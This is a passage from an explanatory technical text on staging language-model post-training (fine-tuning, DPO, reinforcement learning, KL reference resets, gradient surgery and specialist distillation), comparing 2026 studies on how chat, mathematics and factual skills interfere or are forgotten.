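1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reason at length before it answers, by imitating other models.
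2. DPO provides a signal that imitation no longer can. More fine-tuning on reasoning from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, but pairing such answers with much weaker ones, from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, made it better.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the model further on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. A program checks the answers where it can, and a language model judges the rest.

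The developers published scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each stage, and again after they had run the last stage for three times as long:

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
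| PopQA (short factual questions) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the chat score on AlpacaEval by 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning then erased the gain, even though its prompts included chat. Accuracy on PopQA rose by 4 points after DPO and fell by 6 after reinforcement learning. These changes are too large to be measurement noise, since repeated evaluations of the same model typically differ by about 0.2 points on PopQA and 1.2 on AlpacaEval. The PopQA score counts only right answers, so the model may have lost facts or just guessed less often.

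The pipeline in *Limite 1B* (2026) uses a different order. It starts with distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), DPO and reinforcement learning, then returns to supervised fine-tuning in short stages. After each of these short stages, the developers average the new weights with earlier ones, much like the merging of base and tuned models described earlier. They see supervised fine-tuning as introducing abilities and reinforcement learning as sharpening them.

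### What the KL penalty protects between stages

Whether a second stage preserves the first depends partly on which model serves as the reference. Suppose the first stage starts from a model π₀ and reaches its optimum for a reward r₁ at strength β₁. Up to rescaling, the result is

π₁ = π₀ × exp(r₁/β₁)

The second stage has a reward r₂ and a strength β₂. If developers reset the reference model to π₁, the new optimum is

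π₂ = π₀ × exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)

If the second stage uses the first stage's model as its reference, two-stage training has the same optimum as a single stage with both rewards added together. If the second stage keeps the original model π₀ as its reference, the optimum is proportional to π₀ × exp(r₂/β₂), which doesn't depend on the first reward.

For example, π₀ might give answers A and B equally often. The first stage rewards A by 0.2 more than B, the second rewards B by 0.1 more than A, and β is 0.1 in both. With a reset, the final model favours A by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Without one, the first stage has no effect on the final model, which favours B by the same odds.

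A reset also makes the first stage's faults harder to undo. If preference training has led the model to name nearly every fictional doctor Amelia, the next stage's penalty discourages it from using other names again.

Neither choice of reference fully protects chat during a mathematics stage, because the penalty averages over only the prompts in that stage. It limits changes to the model's answers to mathematics problems but doesn't measure changes to its stories. In the ideal theory this doesn't matter, but a real network uses the same weights for both, so training on mathematics can also change the stories.

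Olmo 3 lacked even this limited protection in its last stage. According to Karouzos and colleagues, its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model near the DPO checkpoint.

With resets, the formula gives the same result whichever stage comes first. If order matters in an experiment, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as shared weights or training that stops short of the optimum.

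### Chat and mathematics, in sequence and together

Training order mattered when Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on chat and mathematics in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. Mathematics had a verifiable reward, and a reward model scored the chat responses. In sequential runs, the model trained for two passes on one dataset and then two on the other, with the reference model reset in between. Mixed runs included both kinds of prompt in every batch, kept the base model as the reference and took the same total number of steps.

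The mathematics column averages three benchmarks. The chat column averages WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and a creative writing test. The chat average can be negative because WildBench scores range from −100 to 100.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen-2.5-7B, chat | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
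| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed equally | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |
| Mixed, with global gradient surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Mixed, with modular gradient surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 33.5 | 32.8 |

Qwen did slightly better on both measures when trained on chat first. Its chat score ended 9.6 points below the chat-only run when mathematics came first, while its mathematics score ended only 0.9 points below the mathematics-only run when chat came first. Cai and colleagues attribute the advantage of chat first to entropy, which usually falls during mathematics training and rises during chat training. A model that has become less random tries fewer alternatives in the next stage and so learns less. They therefore recommend training first on the domain that keeps entropy high.

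Llama's results contradict this advice. Mathematics training wiped out its chat score, and its average over all benchmarks was higher with mathematics first (27.9) than with chat first (21.5). Training on chat first was better for only one of the two models.

Some of the forgetting may be due to the training settings. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001 in chat and mixed training but 0.0001 or zero in mathematics training, so the model was freer to drift when mathematics came second. A longer second stage also lowered Qwen's chat score. After four passes through the chat data, two passes through the mathematics data left the score at 47.2, and four left it at 40.3.

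The largest loss came when Cai and colleagues added a third stage, on following instructions. Qwen scored 59.9 on mathematics when the order was chat, mathematics, instructions, but only 0.9 when it was mathematics, chat, instructions. A score this close to zero may mean the model stopped writing answers in the expected format. In earlier trials, mathematics scores held up through a chat stage only if the mathematics reward had enforced a strict format.

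Changing the proportions of data in a mixed run didn't remove the conflict. A larger share of mathematics always raised Qwen's mathematics score, but even at 90% mathematics the score was lower than in the mathematics-only run. The chat score had no simple relationship to the share of chat data.

### Gradient conflict and gradient surgery

The gradient of a reward is the direction of change in the weights that raises that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step along one then lowers the other reward. Cai and colleagues found that the gradients for chat and mathematics conflicted frequently throughout training.

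A model with two weights might have a mathematics gradient of (2, 0) and a chat gradient of (−1, 1), whose dot product is −2. Ordinary mixed training adds the two gradients to get a step of (1, 1). This step changes each reward by roughly the step's dot product with that reward's gradient, so the mathematics reward improves by 2 and the chat reward by 0.

Gradient surgery, an older technique from multi-task learning, first removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The mathematics gradient becomes (1, 1), the chat gradient becomes (0, 1), and their sum is (1, 2). Mathematics still improves by 2 units, and chat now improves by 1.

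Cai and colleagues propose a modular version that does this separately for each component of the network, such as one layer's attention block. A conflict in one component then doesn't alter the update to another where the two gradients agree. The extra calculation took under three minutes in a run of about 30 hours.

Compared with plain mixing, modular surgery raised the average over all benchmarks by 4.5 points for Qwen and 4.3 for Llama. Global surgery, which treats the whole network as one component, scored only 0.7 points lower on Qwen and 0.1 lower on Llama, so most of the gain came from surgery in general rather than from splitting the network into components.

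The gain for Qwen may also be partly luck. Nearly all of its chat improvement came from AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 26.2 to 59.3, while its scores on the other two chat tests rose by 1.2 and 3.5 points. When Cai and colleagues added instruction-following data, plain mixing alone reached a chat score of 49.3, so the two-domain baseline may have been unusually weak. With three domains, surgery's overall advantage shrank to 0.4 points for Qwen but grew to 5.3 for Llama.

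### Five domains with little interference

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. They trained one model on all five domains together and five specialists on one domain each, then combined the specialists in several ways.

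Across nine benchmarks, the mixed model averaged 61.2. The best combination of specialists averaged 61.6, and the best method that simply merged their weights averaged 61.0. Training in one domain often raised scores in another. Training on mathematics alone raised the score on GPQA's science questions from 42.7 to 58.5, while training on science raised it to 53.8.

The choice of domains could explain why this study found so little interference. All five had verifiable rewards, and mathematics, code and science reward careful reasoning toward one correct result. None required the model to please a reader, and the benchmarks included no open-ended chat. Another difference is that Cai and colleagues started from base models, so reinforcement learning also had to teach them to hold a conversation. The models in *To Mix or To Merge* had already learned the basics from examples, nearly a third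 of which were chat.

### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Another experiment suggests that chat and mathematics don't have to interfere either. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out that chat training usually differs from mathematics training in both its prompts and its reward, so they varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, without a KL penalty, on 5,000 prompts from mathematics competitions, from a web collection of questions in many subjects, or from open-ended chat. For the first two sets, the reward came either from a verifier with access to the right answer or from a reward model without it. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so their reward always came from the reward model.

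| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
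| Mathematics and chat mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics and chat mixed, each with its own reward | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Chat training transferred to mathematics better than mathematics training transferred to chat. Chat training improved MATH-500 almost as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0% of the problems, so the gain wasn't just from better formatting. Verifier training improved chat much less than chat training did. Replacing the verifier with a reward model hardly helped on mathematics prompts but added 12.7 AlpacaEval points on web questions. A reward model can favour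 better responses only if the prompts allow responses to differ in more than the final answer.

Training this model on mixed prompts with a single preference reward kept the mathematics gains and most of the chat gains. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already reward correctness to some extent. That is more plausible for mathematics, where a judge can follow the working, than for an obscure date, where a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

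The sequential runs scored highest on mathematics and Arena-Hard, but they also had twice as much training as the mixed ones. Among the sequential runs, training on mathematics first gave better mathematics scores, while starting with chat gave a better AlpacaEval score. Together with the split between Qwen and Llama, this suggests that no order is best for every model. After the chat stage, a second stage on mathematics lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2, while one on the broader web questions lowered it only to 60.4.

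Each run took only about three hours on eight GPUs, so interference might still appear in longer training. The AlpacaEval scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the chat-trained model 21.9 instead of 61.2, although it ranked the three models it scored in the same order.

### Training specialists and combining them

Several developers now train a separate specialist for each domain and then teach a single model to imitate them all. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) attributes this trend to weak training signals and interference when one model learns many domains by reinforcement learning.

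*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of open-weight models, describes how this approach entirely replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards for its own domain. The final model, called the student, learns from more than ten specialists by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the specialist for that domain supplies its own probability for every possible next token, and training minimises

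sum over specialists of weight × KL(π ‖ π_specialist)

Distillation suits the two aims in principle because the student's loss is lowest when it matches the specialist's whole distribution, and no reward favours a single best answer. A fiction specialist could therefore train with a large β or a diversity reward and pass on its variety, while a facts specialist could train with a small β. A student that can't match every specialist may still drop rare answers, because the distillation objective is a reverse KL.

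*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists in a similar way and reports that the student's entropy fell but did not collapse. The team rejected the simpler method of fine-tuning the student on the specialists' answers, because the student would get no guidance on the situations its own mistakes lead to. *Replay, Don't Resample* nevertheless proposes training on recorded specialist runs, because generating new runs takes a lot of compute for long tasks.

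The student can recover most of what the specialists learned. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the student kept 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The paper's method begins by merging the specialists' weights, so they must all have been trained from the same starting model.

Results are worse on tasks that the distillation data doesn't cover. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B and distilled them back into the same model. When they distilled one specialist at a time, the student reached 97% of the specialist's score on two easier benchmarks but scored 8.6 points below the original model on three harder ones. The specialists scored 11.4 points below the original model on those harder benchmarks.

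The grouping of benchmarks exaggerates these losses. Wang and colleagues counted a benchmark as inside the training range only if every specialist kept at least 97% of the original score, so any test where a specialist fell below that went into the other group. The comparison between methods is more informative. On the harder benchmarks, students with several specialists lost 11.2 points on average, while mixed reinforcement learning lost 15.7.

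They also tested tasks that combine two skills, such as programming with very long documents. For these, the students learned from separately obtained teachers instead of specialists trained from their own base model. The students improved on the separate skills but scored 18% to 24% below the best teachers on the combined tasks. The story about the drummer boy at Waterloo is also a combined task. If the prompt goes to the fiction specialist, the student learns to vary the boy's name from a model that may get the year wrong. If it goes to the facts specialist, the student may learn to get the year right but not to vary the name.

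### Cost, forgetting and diagnosis

Mixed training takes the least compute to cover many domains. *To Mix or To Merge* reports about 10,100 GPU-hours for the mixed run, compared with 15,800 for the five specialists and another 1,500 to distill them. Merging the specialists' weights would avoid the distillation, but the specialists would still have to be trained. Separate training is more attractive when the specialists already exist, or when a developer expects to update one domain often. Training one model in consecutive stages leaves no specialists to combine, but it carries the greatest risk of forgetting, because prompts from earlier stages no longer appear in the training data.

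Rehearsal reduces forgetting in any of these schemes. Wang and colleagues also trained the student to reproduce the original model's behaviour during distillation. This raised scores on five of eight benchmarks outside the training range and lowered them only slightly within it. Like DPH-RL's stored answers, rehearsal works by applying a penalty to prompts that the new reward doesn't cover.

Training in stages makes problems easier to trace. A developer who sees Olmo 3's chat score fall between two checkpoints knows which stage to change, but a mixed run doesn't provide that information. Mixed training can also do damage that benchmark scores don't reveal. *To Mix or To Merge* tested how well each model could read its own reasoning and judge whether the answer was right. The mixed model scored only 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the fine-tuned starting model, 82.3 for the merged model and 81.0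 for the distilled model. On the nine benchmarks alone, the mixed and distilled models would have seemed equal.

This self-checking test is the closest any of these comparisons came to measuring calibration, but it doesn't show whether answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. The comparisons tested factual recall almost as little. Cai and colleagues included PopQA, but only as part of an average with general knowledge and logic puzzles. Yin and colleagues tested science questions but not recall of obscure facts, and Wang and colleagues focused on mathematics, code, tool use and long documents. None of the four compared several responses to the same open-ended prompt. Yin and colleagues found that training raised pass@k on AIME for every k up to 32, but this shows only that the model's attempts were still varied enough to reach correct answers in mathematics.

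Only the smaller Olmo 3 Think model, with 7 billion parameters, has results for facts, chat and variety at each stage. Between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, its PopQA accuracy rose from 20.8% to 23.7% and its AlpacaEval score rose from 43.9 to 52.1. But the semantic diversity of its stories, already less than half the base model's, fell by another 17% over the same period.
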